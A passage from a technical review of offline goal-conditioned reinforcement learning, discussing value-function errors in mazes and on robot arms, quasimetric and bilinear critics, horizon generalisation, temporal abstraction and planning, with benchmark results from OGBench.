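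It is hard to tell how much of BREEZE's improvement comes from its treatment of unseen actions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced only the diffusion policy with a simpler one, the four-legged robot's score on RND data fell from 725 to 530. It fell to 685 when they replaced only the new networks with the original ones. They did not report results for a version without V, and they ran these tests on full datasets, where unseen actions matter least. They also chose several of BREEZE's settings separately for each domain and dataset, but mostly used default settings for the rival methods.

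A full BREEZE training run takes up to 39 hours, compared with 4 for FB and 12 for VC-FB. But after a fifth of the training steps, which took 4 to 8 hours, BREEZE already averaged 398, more than FB did at the end of training.

### The limits of pessimism

Suppose the recordings from the five-cell corridor show only steps to the left from cell 3, and the goal is cell 5. A conservative penalty lowers the estimate for going right, so the agent avoids an action missing from its data but never reaches the goal. The penalty would lower the estimate in the same way if a pit lay to the right, because it depends on whether an action is in the data and how high its estimate is, not on what the action does.

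Pessimism can therefore help when the recordings contain a good route but overestimated values lead the agent away from it, as in the maze without leftward actions. No single recording has to contain the whole route. Zheng and colleagues tested BREEZE in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four subtasks in a row. In one of the two datasets, no recording completes a whole task. BREEZE still did much better than FB in the kitchen, so a policy can stay near recorded actions and combine them in new ways.

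When the dataset lacks the necessary behaviour, better coverage helps far more than a penalty. On the walking task, FB scored 184 with the small RND sample. The value penalty raised this to 446, but plain FB reached 821 with the full RND dataset. Across all tasks, the best conservative version scored 133 on the full random dataset, and FB scored 111. On the full RND dataset, each of the three methods scored nearly 400.

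An agent can score low on random data because of its learning method, even when the data is useful. When trained on the small random sample from the maze, for example, VC-FB scored 26 on reaching the top left room, where every episode starts, while GC-IQL scored 925 with the same data. Both methods scored at or near zero on reaching the other three rooms.

Jeen and colleagues also took walker models trained on the small random sample and continued training them on RND data, which was better. These models improved no faster than new ones trained from scratch.

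The penalty is also limited because it applies only in recorded states. If the agent reaches a state unlike any in the data, training has not directly lowered the value estimates there, and whether they are low anyway depends on how the network extrapolates. The penalty also does not help if the physics changes and a recorded action has a new effect, because it raises the values of recorded actions.

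## Unseen goals: a maze value function that ignores walls

A value function can also be wrong when the agent takes only recorded actions and only the goal is new. The value that a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) gives for a new goal depends on which states and goals the network treats as similar.

"Unseen goal" has at least three meanings. Suppose some recordings show a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, and others from the table to a sink. Carrying the cup from the shelf to the sink is a new pairing, because both places are in the data but no single recording goes from one to the other. A windowsill where no recorded cup stood is a new location. Stacking two cups is a new kind of goal if no recording contains a stack. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) lists generalisation to unseen goals among the abilities that OGBench tests, but in OGBench's mazes the unseen goals are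 mostly new pairings.

### High values behind a wall

In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) mapped the values that several offline methods learned in a simulated maze for a four-legged robot. The training data covered only short trips. One method, goal-conditioned implicit V-learning (GCIVL), trains a fully connected network by bootstrapping from recorded steps alone, so unrecorded actions never enter its targets. It still gave high values to states that were physically close to the goal but on the other side of a wall, which Kang, Kim and Oh call overgeneralization.

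The error can be large. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), as in the corridor, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and a state d steps away is worth at most γ^d. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state 200 steps away is worth 0.99^200, or about 0.13. If the network values that state as though it were one step away, it returns 0.99, more than seven times the correct value. A greedy agent would walk up to the wall and stay there.

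Bootstrapping is slow to correct this. If every state in a dead end has an estimate of 0.99, the discounted target for each is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. One round of updates therefore removes only 1% of the value, and the network can restore it because it tends to give neighbouring positions similar values.

The problem also occurs without bootstrapping. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) trained critics by contrastive learning, which teaches them to tell goals that the agent later reached from goals reached in other episodes. In a U-shaped corridor, critics based on straight-line (Euclidean) distance between embeddings also gave high values across the wall. The change in the robot's position that would raise Q fastest tended to point into the wall. A simulated humanoid trained this way ran at the wall, vaulted over it and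 fell on landing.

### Swapping the network and the training objective

One method in the maze study, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), produced values that followed the corridors. QRL differs from GCIVL in both its network and its training objective, so Kang, Kim and Oh swapped them to find out which one mattered.

QRL's network is the interval quasimetric embedding (IQE). A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ in each direction. IQE turns each state into lists of numbers and measures the total length covered by the intervals from the state's numbers up to the goal's numbers. If a state has the numbers (0, 1) and the goal has (3, 2), the intervals run from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 2. The second lies inside the first, so the distance is 3. In the opposite direction, no number rises, so the distance is 0. The full network combines many such lengths.

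QRL's objective pushes states and goals as far apart as it can while limiting the length of each recorded step. The four combinations gave these maps:

| Network | GCIVL's objective | QRL's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High values leak through walls | Training is unstable and the values are unusable |
| IQE | The leak is much weaker | Values follow the corridors |

In the middle column, only the network changes and the leak shrinks, which is the main evidence that the architecture causes the leak. QRL's objective can't fix the leak by itself, since it fails with an ordinary network. That failure makes sense because nothing stops an ordinary network from increasing distances without limit, while the triangle inequality stops IQE from making a distance longer than the recorded route.

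The triangle inequality also makes a leak harder to fit. Suppose a state s lies behind the wall, 200 steps from the goal g. A state w lies 20 steps along the route from s to g, so it is 180 steps from g, and the way back from w to s also takes 20 steps. Since d(w, g) ≤ d(w, s) + d(s, g), a network that obeys the inequality and gets d(w, g) and d(w, s) right must put s at least 160 steps from g. With a discount of 0.99, the value of s is then at most 0.20. An ordinary network could get the same two distances right and still return 0.99 for s.

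The swap is limited evidence because Kang, Kim and Oh judged the maps by eye, for four goals in a single maze. But they also found the same leak in two other offline methods with ordinary networks.

There are remedies besides changing the architecture. Klein and colleagues point to earlier work in which Euclidean critics learned a maze's layout once their networks were deep enough. They instead measure distances in hyperbolic space, which has room for many branching routes because it expands rapidly away from any point. In a U-shaped maze, their humanoid with 64-layer networks spent about 240 steps at the goal, while an earlier Euclidean agent with 1,024 layers spent around 100. But in an open arena, where the shortest route is a straight line, the hyperbolic agents did worse than Euclidean ones until the researchers made the space almost flat.

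### Quasimetrics in mazes and on robot arms

A value function that captures a maze's layout well doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that QRL's policies often reached their goals but relied heavily on bumping into walls, which hurt their performance in larger mazes.

The results on robot arms were much worse. OGBench's Cube tasks require an arm to move and stack cubes, and its Scene task involves a drawer, a window, locks and a cube. In tests by Kang, Kim and Oh, QRL succeeded in at most 5% of attempts at any of these tasks, while GCIVL with its ordinary network reached 53% with one cube and 42% on Scene. QRL's objective also failed on robot arms when combined with an ordinary network, but GCIVL's objective did not collapse when combined with IQE. So QRL's objective seems to have caused the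 near-total failure, whereas the network caused the leak in the maze.

IQE itself sometimes lowers scores on robot-arm tasks. With GCXVL, a related method that uses a different loss, IQE's best score with one cube was 28%, against 47% for an ordinary network. With two cubes, IQE did slightly better, at 40% against 37%. Kang, Kim and Oh suggest that enforcing the triangle inequality may hinder training, because the optimal distances obey it but the rough estimates made along the way don't have to, and forcing them to may make them harder to improve.

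Even in mazes, the benefit depends on the training method. Klein and colleagues cite maze tests in which a contrastive agent with a quasimetric critic performed poorly.

### Separate embeddings for states and goals

Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL), the method that Kang, Kim and Oh propose, uses a looser structure:

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖.

One network, φ_S, turns the state into a list of 64 numbers, and another, φ_G, does the same for the goal. The value is minus the straight-line distance between the two lists. Values are negative because each step gives a reward of −1, instead of a reward of 1 on arrival. Training can place two physically neighbouring states far apart in this learned space if the route between them is long.

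With different networks for states and goals, V doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. The distances still limit one another, since d(s, g) can't exceed d(s, g′) + d(s′, g′) + d(s′, g) for any other state s′ and goal g′. In the maze maps, this constraint was enough to remove most of the leak without the full quasimetric property.

However, the formula alone doesn't determine whether a critic leaks. The leaking critics of Klein and colleagues also used the negative Euclidean distance between two separately learned embeddings, although one of their networks also took the action as an input. When Kang, Kim and Oh trained a contrastive critic of this form on recordings, they saw little leakage but irregular ripples all over the map. The training method and data must therefore matter as well as the architecture.

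LAVL also has a continuity term, which penalises sudden jumps in value along a recorded step from s to s′:

max{0, (V(s, g) − V(s′, g))² − δ²}.

The threshold δ is 1 + (1 − γ) times the average absolute value in the current batch. With γ = 0.999 and an average value of −100, δ is 1.1. A change of 1 then adds no penalty, while a change of 5 adds 25 − 1.21 = 23.79. When each step has a reward of −1, the true values of neighbouring states differ by at most 1, so correct values incur no penalty. The penalty also doesn't smooth values through walls, because no recorded step passes through one.

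*Physics-informed Value Learner for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already tried a similar idea, keeping the gradient of the value function close to a constant size. Its value map for a giant maze followed the layout, unlike the map from HIQL, the method it modified. LAVL compares values at recorded neighbours instead, so it doesn't need to compute that gradient.

LAVL uses a two-level policy from HIQL. The upper level proposes a subgoal 10 to 100 steps ahead, depending on the task, and the lower level picks actions to reach it. Both levels learn by imitating recorded behaviour, with more weight on the parts that raised V. LAVL's scores therefore measure how useful the values are for training a policy. The study didn't use the values to guide a frozen policy.

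### Results on OGBench

Kang, Kim and Oh tested 22 datasets with eight training runs each. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the hardest datasets. In the "stitch" datasets, each recording covers only a short trip. OTA is a variant of HIQL that learns values over groups of steps.

| Dataset | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 50 | 0 | 52 | 95 |
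| Four-legged robot, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 3 | 79 | 80 |
| One cube | 53 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Scene | 42 | 5 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

LAVL had the best score on 20 of the 22 datasets, including one tie. OTA beat it on the other two, both humanoid mazes with longer recordings. Across the maze tasks, LAVL's success rate was 1.1% lower on stitch data than on longer recordings, while OTA's was 18.6% lower and HIQL's was 36.9% lower. From medium to giant mazes, the success rate fell from 94% to 85% for LAVL, from 89% to 68% for OTA and from 87% to 21% for HIQL.

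The count of 20 depends on how the researchers ran one competing method, CGCIVL. They reran it with a two-level policy and learned subgoals on every task, whereas its published version used the robot's coordinates in some mazes and a single-level policy for the cubes. Against its published scores, LAVL would lead on 17 datasets. The rerun compares the value functions more evenly, but a user could get the published scores from CGCIVL with the right settings.

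These maze tasks test new pairings of states and goals, but the network has had some training on similar pairs. LAVL draws 30% to 50% of the goals for value training at random from the whole dataset, so a state and its goal can come from different recordings. When no recording joins the two, the value estimate has to come from bootstrapping and from how the network generalises.

Part of LAVL's success comes from its two-level policy. In the giant maze with longer recordings, the four-legged robot succeeded in 0% of attempts with GCIVL and 1% with LAVL's value network added. HIQL, which has a two-level policy and an ordinary value network, reached 65%, and LAVL reached 83%. The value network made much more difference with stitch data, where HIQL reached only 2%.

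The continuity term was less important overall. It raised the point robot's score in the giant stitch maze from 28% to 91%, but lowered the score with one cube from 79% to 66%. The researchers switched it off for the humanoid and the cubes. On Scene, its contribution is hard to judge because the table that isolates it lists HIQL at 69%, the same as LAVL without the term, while the main results list HIQL at 38%.

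Kang, Kim and Oh also tried other distance functions in LAVL, with several strengths of the continuity term. In the giant stitch mazes, IQE matched LAVL's own network for the four-legged robot and the humanoid, with each function at its best setting. A symmetric distance that uses the same network for states and goals also matched it. On Scene, neither alternative got above 26%, while LAVL reached 87%. Separate embeddings for states and goals therefore seem to matter more for handling objects than for keeping the value function from ignoring walls.

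Kang, Kim and Oh also tested how well the values rank states. On an expert's route to the goal, each state should have a higher value than the ones before it, so they counted the share of pairs in the right order. Long mazes require a discount close to 1. As the discount approached 1, the share for ordinary networks fell in some cases towards 0.5, the level expected from random ordering, while the share for LAVL's network stayed high. The test covers only states on a good route, so it would miss a wrongly high value in a dead end.

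### Splitting Q into two parts

An earlier approach also relied on architecture, but aimed at unseen combinations of familiar inputs. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, write

Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a)·φ(s, g).

Here f describes what the action does in the current state, and φ describes where the agent should go from that state to reach the goal. Q is high when the two vectors align. Schaul and colleagues had used a simpler product, f(s, a)·φ(g), in which a goal has the same vector in every state. A fixed goal vector is too rigid for a maze, where the direction the agent should go changes at every corner.

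Suppose the training data includes turning left at a junction to reach goal A and turning right there to reach goal B. An ordinary network has no example of turning left for goal B. In the bilinear network, f has already been trained on turning left at the junction, and φ on the junction with goal B.

Familiar parts don't fully determine the answer, though. If f is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, the example of turning right for B fixes only the second number in φ for goal B. The first number, which is the value of turning left, could be anything unless other training examples determine it. The network must also have been trained on the junction together with goal B in some form, so the factorisation helps less when the pairing of state and goal is new.

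Hong and colleagues tested the bilinear network on a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand, with new experience collected during training. It learned faster than an ordinary network on four of eight arm tasks and six of eight hand tasks. They also trained the arm on goals in the left half of the space and then moved the goals to the right half, or trained it on goals near the centre and then moved them further out. The bilinear network adapted faster to the new locations during additional training, so this result doesn't show zero-shot generalisation.

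They also tried freezing f and retraining only φ, which should be enough if f contains no information about goals. This version beat the ordinary network but levelled off well below the one that retrained both parts, so training hadn't fully separated the two kinds of knowledge.

### New locations without further training

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the zero-shot version of this test. They trained offline agents on recordings with goals in only part of the space, such as the right side of a table, and tested them on goals elsewhere. The benchmark has 26 tasks, 17 of them with unseen goals.

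| Method | Familiar goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60% | 22% |
| DDPG with relabelled goals | 45% | 24% |
| CQL with relabelled goals | 69% | 47% |
| GOAT | 91% | 71% |

DDPG is a standard method with no protection against overestimated actions, and CQL is the conservative method from single-task offline learning. Yang and colleagues propose GOAT, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. It also gives more weight to states and goals for which several value functions produce different estimates, since this suggests that the data has few examples of them.

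Yang and colleagues argue that pessimism makes it harder for agents to reach new goals. In a simple test with a moving point, they trained agents on clean expert recordings with goals mostly on the upper half of a circle. The agent trained with CQL, a pessimistic method, stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half. But on the full benchmark, CQL did better than DDPG on unseen goals, so some pessimism was better than none. Comparing CQL with GOAT tests their argument better, because GOAT keeps the policy near recorded actions without lowering the value of all other actions.

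In the moving-point test, the best action is to move along g − s, up to a maximum step size. This rule is linear apart from the limit, so a network that extrapolates linearly has a good chance of getting it right. There are also no walls, so goals that are physically closer take less time to reach. Equating physical closeness with closeness in time therefore helps here, although it misleads a value function in a maze.

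New kinds of goal have had less testing. OGBench's Cube and Scene tasks come closest to testing them. Their training data comes from scripted controllers that move objects at random, and the tests require combining those individual moves into longer plans that aren't in the data, such as building a stack or unlocking a drawer before opening it. LAVL's fall from 83% with one cube to 11% with three suggests that such combinations are still hard. All these goals are also target states of the same objects, and none of the experiments used a different kind of goal, such as keeping up a certain speed.

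## Distant goals: from short journeys to long ones

Distance alone can make a goal hard to reach. In OGBench's giant mazes, the recordings in the stitch datasets last 200 to 400 steps, while the longest routes in the benchmark take about 3,000. The agent may have training data from every place along a route and still have no reliable estimate of the whole distance.

### Why the signal fades

Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent arrives. The value of a state d steps from the goal is then

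V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this approaches −100 as d grows. The table compares each state with one 25 steps closer to the goal.

| Steps to the goal | Value | Value 25 steps closer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −39.50 | −22.22 | 17.28 |
| 100 | −63.40 | −52.94 | 10.46 |
| 500 | −99.34 | −99.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | −99.996 | −99.994 | 0.001 |

At 500 steps from the goal, overestimating the farther state's value by 0.1 and underestimating the nearer one's by 0.1 reverses their order, although each error is only about 0.1% of the value. The same errors would not change the order at 50 steps.

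In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in HIQL, the method with a two-level policy. They followed near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps and compared HIQL's learned values with the true ones. The values agreed near the goal, but further away the learned values often fell when they should have risen. HIQL's upper level learns to favour subgoals that raise the value, so a value difference with the wrong sign trains it to favour the wrong subgoals.

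A test of whether HIQL's upper level was at fault replaced it with an oracle that always gave the next maze cell on the shortest route. HIQL had succeeded in less than 20% of attempts on many of the eight mazes tested. With the oracle and the same lower level, success rose to around 90%. The robot could already walk to nearby places, but the upper level was choosing poor intermediate goals.

Training the agent on more distant goals is not a simple fix, because it can also harm performance. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained by imitation became worse at reaching nearby goals as the goals in their training data moved further away. Distance only partly explained the decline. Some ways of including distant goals did little harm, while adding unrelated states as goals consistently lowered performance.

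### Planning invariance and horizon generalisation

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when an agent that has learned only short journeys can complete long ones, using two definitions.

A policy has planning invariance if it takes the same action whether it receives the final goal or a waypoint on the way there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w is the waypoint that a planner picks between s and g.

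A robot with this property sets off in the same direction whether it is told to go to the kitchen or to the door on the way there, so splitting the journey into stages gives it no advantage. The definition allows poor planners, so the theory concerns planners that minimise a quasimetric.

A policy has horizon generalisation if being optimal for all start-goal pairs less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for all pairs. In practice, policies have this property to varying degrees, and the informal definition requires only that training on nearby goals improves success on distant ones.

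The theory uses the successor distance, which is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the discounted number of visits to the goal by an agent that starts at the goal, and the denominator is the same quantity for an agent that starts at state s. When actions have deterministic effects, each extra step multiplies the denominator by γ and so adds log(1/γ) to the distance. For γ = 0.99, that is about 0.01 per step, whether the goal is 5 steps away or 500. Unlike the change in value, the change in exact successor distance per step therefore doesn't shrink as the goal gets farther away, but a network still has to learn these distances from data in which pairs of states far apart are rare.

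Myers and colleagues prove that a policy that always reduces such a distance as much as possible can be planning invariant. If w lies on a shortest route from s to g, then d(s, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g). An action that makes the best progress towards w also makes the best progress towards g, because d(w, g) stays the same. If several actions are equally good, the policy has to break the tie the same way whether the goal is w or g.

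### From 10 steps to 20, 40 and beyond

The proof that short-range skill extends to long range uses induction, doubling the distance each time. Suppose the policy acts optimally for every pair of states less than c = 10 steps apart.

If a goal is 16 steps away, a shortest route to it has a midpoint 8 steps from the start. The policy acts optimally towards that midpoint because it is less than 10 steps away. The policy takes the same action when given the goal itself, by planning invariance, so its first step towards the goal is also optimal. The goal is now 15 steps away, and the argument applies again from the new state. It works for every goal less than 20 steps away.

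Once the policy can reach goals 20 steps away, the same reasoning extends its range to 40. A goal 36 steps away, for example, has a midpoint 18 steps away, which the policy can already reach. Repeating this gives 80, 160 and so on. Eight doublings from 20 bring the range to 5,120 steps, more than the longest routes in OGBench.

The theory depends on the assumption that short-range skill holds everywhere. If the robot has never learned to get through a particular doorway, every long route through it fails, however well the robot moves elsewhere. Myers and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover completely unseen states. It covers new pairings of familiar places at distances the agent hasn't practised. In practice, the assumption requires training data with good coverage.

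The argument also requires planning invariance. Without it, a policy could be perfect for goals up to 10 steps away and still choose a bad action for a goal 11 steps away. Myers and colleagues construct such a policy.

A learned distance can obey the triangle inequality and still be wrong. Suppose a network gives the right distance up to 15 steps and returns 15 for anything further. Its outputs obey the inequality, since capping a distance can't break it, and they are correct for every pair less than 10 steps apart. But if the goal is 30 steps away, a step closer and a step further away both leave the estimate at 15, so the estimate gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The proof avoids this problem by using the exact successor distance. A learning method has to raise its estimates for distant pairs to the length of the shortest route, as QRL's objective is meant to do.

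Real policies also lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of success that remains after a doubling, and define a policy's reach as the sum of its success over all distances. With η = 0.1, the reach is only 1.125 times what it would be with no generalisation. With η = 0.5 or above, it is infinite, because each doubling adds a range of distances twice as wide as the last while keeping at least half the success.

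A policy with infinite reach can still fail most of the time on distant goals. If it always succeeds at 10 steps and η is 0.8, it succeeds 80% of the time at 20 steps, 64% at 40 and 13% at 5,120. With η = 0.5, its success rate at 5,120 steps is 0.2%.

### Training on short journeys, testing on long ones

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a small maze where a table could store the distance between every pair of cells. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of possible start-goal pairs occurred together in any walk, so most test pairs were new.

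One policy followed the average travel times in the recordings. A second used the same times after path relaxation, which repeatedly replaces each distance d(s, g) with the smallest d(s, w) + d(w, g) over all waypoints w until nothing changes. The relaxed distances gave near-perfect generalisation to distant goals, and the raw averages did much worse. Giving each policy a new waypoint at every step, halfway along the shortest route, did not improve the policy with relaxed distances, as planning invariance predicts. The result is a sound check of the theory but provides little evidence about neural networks, because path relaxation over a complete table is almost the same as running a shortest-path algorithm.

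The next test replaced the table with networks in the same maze. Most were contrastive critics. Some used an ordinary network to compute the distance, and others used the straight-line distance between two embeddings. CMD-1, a method that combined contrastive training with a quasimetric network, kept about 80% of its success when the goals were twice as far away. The critics with straight-line distances kept about half, and the one with an ordinary network did worse.

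CMD-1 also lost the least performance when the researchers removed its waypoints. Methods that were more planning invariant, meaning that they depended less on waypoints, tended to generalize better to distant goals, though this correlation comes from only a handful of methods in one maze. A random policy was the exception. It was perfectly planning invariant because waypoints made no difference to it, but it was poor even at reaching nearby goals, so it had no skill to extend to distant ones.

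The larger experiments used simulated robots that gathered their own experience during training. A four-legged robot was trained on goals up to 10 metres away, then tested on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the form of the critic affected how far away it could still reach goals, and every method succeeded less often as distance increased. Myers and colleagues repeated the comparison in an S-shaped corridor and with a humanoid, measuring how much success remained when the distance rose from 5 to 10 metres, from 15 to 30, and from 25 to 50. In both settings, CMD-1 generalised better than a contrastive critic that used straight-line distances. Both used the same contrastive loss, so the form of the critic probably explains most of the difference.

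Bootstrapping joins short routes into long ones, so with a table and unlimited data it should achieve horizon generalisation on its own. Myers and colleagues trained two contrastive critics on walks of ten steps and checked how well their estimates satisfied the Bellman equation, which neither had been trained to satisfy. The critic that generalised better to goals over 100 steps away also had the smaller Bellman error throughout training. Bootstrapping may therefore have less error to correct when the network has a suitable form.

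*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the approach to longer routes with a method called MQE. As *Dual Advantage Fields* describes it, MQE trains its distance estimate towards the cost of several recorded steps plus the estimated distance from where they end, and also encourages the distances to satisfy the triangle inequality. MQE was the only method tested that ever succeeded in a set of "colossal" mazes. On the humanoid's giant stitch maze, its success rate was ten times that of HIQL, the best earlier method in the comparison, though HIQL's was only 3%. *Dual Advantage Fields* notes that MQE needs stronger assumptions about the shape of the values than ordinary bootstrapping does, and can perform worse if the quasimetric form doesn't suit the task. This fits the mixed record of quasimetric networks on robot arms.

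### Longer steps for longer journeys

Temporal abstraction deals with fading in a different way, by counting distance in larger units. Ahn and colleagues call their version option-aware temporally abstracted values (OTA), where an option is a sequence of actions treated as one. The usual bootstrapped target looks one recorded step ahead. OTA looks n steps ahead, or as far as the goal if that comes first, and uses

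r + γV(s₊ₙ, g),

where s₊ₙ is the state reached and r is −1 unless that state is the goal. The whole stretch costs 1 and incurs one discount. With n = 20, a goal 1,000 steps away becomes 50 abstract steps away. Only the values that train the upper level of the policy change in this way, while the lower level still learns from single steps.

Ahn and colleagues also tried raising HIQL's discount factor to γ^(1/n), which would give distant values a similar shape. On four difficult mazes, this version succeeded in 0% to 22% of attempts, while OTA succeeded in 37% to 79%. This is probably because a higher discount does not shorten the chain of bootstrapping. Information about a goal 1,000 steps away still has to pass through 1,000 noisy updates, compared with 50 under OTA.

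OTA's values also ranked states better along expert routes. In the humanoid's giant stitch maze, the share of subgoals with a higher value than the current state rose from 71% to 94%. For the four-legged robot in the same kind of maze, it rose only from 91% to 94%, but the success rate rose from 2% to 37%. Either a few wrong directions can ruin a long journey, or the values improved in places off the expert routes.

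The step length n has to suit the task, and Ahn and colleagues tuned it separately for each one. Beyond a certain point, a larger n made the ranking worse. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with a formula. Suppose a subgoal is Δ steps closer to a goal d steps away, and each abstract step covers k ordinary ones. The difference in value, or advantage, is

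A = γ^((d − Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k))/(1 − γ).

The first factor shrinks as the goal moves away, and a larger k slows the shrinking. The second factor measures how sharply the values separate two states Δ steps apart, and a larger k reduces it. With γ = 0.99 and a subgoal 25 steps ahead, the formula gives these advantages:

| Steps to the goal | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
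| 500 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

Each step length gives the largest advantage in one row. When the subgoal is much closer than the goal, the best k is roughly −d log γ, or about d/100 here.

A larger advantage helps only if errors don't grow with it, so Dutenhefner and colleagues trained separate value functions for several step lengths k. They measured how well each one's advantages ranked subgoals by real progress through the maze. The best k increased with distance in every environment, as the formula predicts, up to 3 for the four-legged robot and 13 for the humanoid.

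Their method, GITA, trains one value function V(s, g; k) that takes the step length as an input. For each training example it draws k at random, favouring short steps, and moves V(s, g; k) towards

r + γV(s₊ₖ, g; k).

Like BREEZE's, the loss penalises underestimates more heavily, at 0.7 against 0.3 for overestimates. GITA then trains the upper level of the policy to imitate recorded subgoals, giving each subgoal the weight

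W = the average of exp(βA(k)) over k = 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21,

where β sets how strongly the policy favours high advantages. A step length that can't tell two states apart has an advantage near 0 and contributes a neutral weight of 1. If β is 3 and three step lengths give advantages of 0, 0 and 1, the average weight is 7.4. Averaging the advantages first would give only 2.7. The most informative step length therefore has the most influence, and GITA never needs to estimate the distance to the goal.

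Dutenhefner and colleagues tested GITA on 23 OGBench datasets. Its success rate averaged about 60%, compared with 52% for OTA and 34% for HIQL. But OTA often scored lower in their runs than in those published by Ahn and colleagues. The table averages the success rates (in per cent) from both papers.

| Tasks | HIQL | OTA, rerun | OTA, as published | GITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 mazes, direct readings of the robot's state | 34 | 66 | 73 | 73 |
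| 4 mazes, camera images | 22 | 24 | not tested | 37 |
| 3 robot-arm tasks, direct readings | 20 | 12 | not tested | 15 |
| 3 robot-arm tasks, camera images | 69 | 73 | 73 | 79 |

In the 13 mazes with direct readings, GITA no longer leads when compared with the published scores. The stronger argument for GITA there is convenience, since it used the same five step lengths everywhere. But Dutenhefner and colleagues tuned γ for each task, and by their formula γ affects which step length works best, so they may have indirectly done some of the tuning that GITA is meant to remove.

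Giving the network k as an input seems to matter. When Dutenhefner and colleagues removed that input but still trained on steps of many lengths, the point robot's success rate in the giant maze with longer recordings fell from 82% to 40%.

GITA did poorly on the robot-arm tasks with direct readings, where a method with a single-level policy averaged 53%. Dutenhefner and colleagues attribute GITA's poor results to its two-level policy and the irregular recordings. They note that such tasks are short but require combining several skills.

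Fading isn't the only problem in mazes either. LAVL, which learns from ordinary single steps, reached 82% with the four-legged robot in the giant stitch maze, compared with 38% for GITA.

The distance test is also easier for OTA and GITA than for the robots that trained within 10 metres. Like LAVL, both draw some training goals at random from the whole dataset, so training includes distant goals. Their results show that they learn long distances better, not that they can extend short-range skill to distances absent from training.

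### Planning over the learned values

An earlier repair leaves the value function unchanged and corrects for its errors when the agent uses it. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) describe false peaks in learned values. A false peak is a state that isn't the goal but has a higher value than any other state the agent can reach from it in one step. A greedy agent stays there if it can. Bagatella and Martius prove that a correct goal-conditioned value function has no false peaks, so every one is a learning error.

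An agent with a learned model of the dynamics can look further ahead. It searches for a sequence of H actions whose predicted final state has the highest value, carries out the first action and searches again. With an accurate model and a thorough search, the agent can escape any local peak in the value function if a higher value is reachable within H steps. The usual greedy policy corresponds to H = 1. In four simulated environments with about two hours of exploratory data each, planning usually beat the trained policy network, most clearly when a robot arm had to push an object.

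Larger false peaks need a different remedy, because the search can't reach past them. Bagatella and Martius build a graph from stored states and label each connection with the learned value of getting from one state to the other. They delete the connections with low values, which represent long journeys, and keep just enough to link the agent to the goal. Multiplying the remaining values along a path gives a new estimate for the whole journey. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps from the goal is worth about 0.90, and multiplying the values of three such stretches gives about 0.74, the correct value for 30 steps. The new estimates raised success considerably in the two environments with the longest tasks, a large maze and a room where the agent had to press buttons in order.

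Like the doubling proof, this builds long distances out of short ones and depends on the short ones being right. It also requires more computation at every step, and the search may exploit errors in the dynamics model. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) does much of the work in advance. It spreads a fixed set of keypoints over the recorded states and computes the shortest routes between them, so the policy only has to move from one keypoint to the next.

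## Larger problems: state abstraction from small tasks to big ones

The theory of horizon generalisation covers new pairings of familiar places. In a larger problem, the agent may also face places it has never visited, or more objects than any training task contained. One way to deal with them is state abstraction, in which the agent treats many different situations as the same when it chooses an action. Temporal abstraction instead merges the steps of a journey. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when state abstraction lets an agent trained on small tasks succeed on larger ones.

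### The warm-cold lattice

The main example formalises the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid with a hidden goal, and it never observes its position. After each move, it observes "warm" if it got closer to the goal and "cold" if it got farther away. The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and at a fixed, larger distance in testing.

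An agent that had memorised the best action for each position would not know what to do at a new one. But suppose an agent moves up and then right, and both moves are warm. The goal is probably up and to the right, so continuing that way makes sense whether the goal is 3 steps away or 300. According to Mustakim and Lehnert, tracking eight movement directions is enough to reach the goal in near-optimal time, and this number doesn't grow with the distance.

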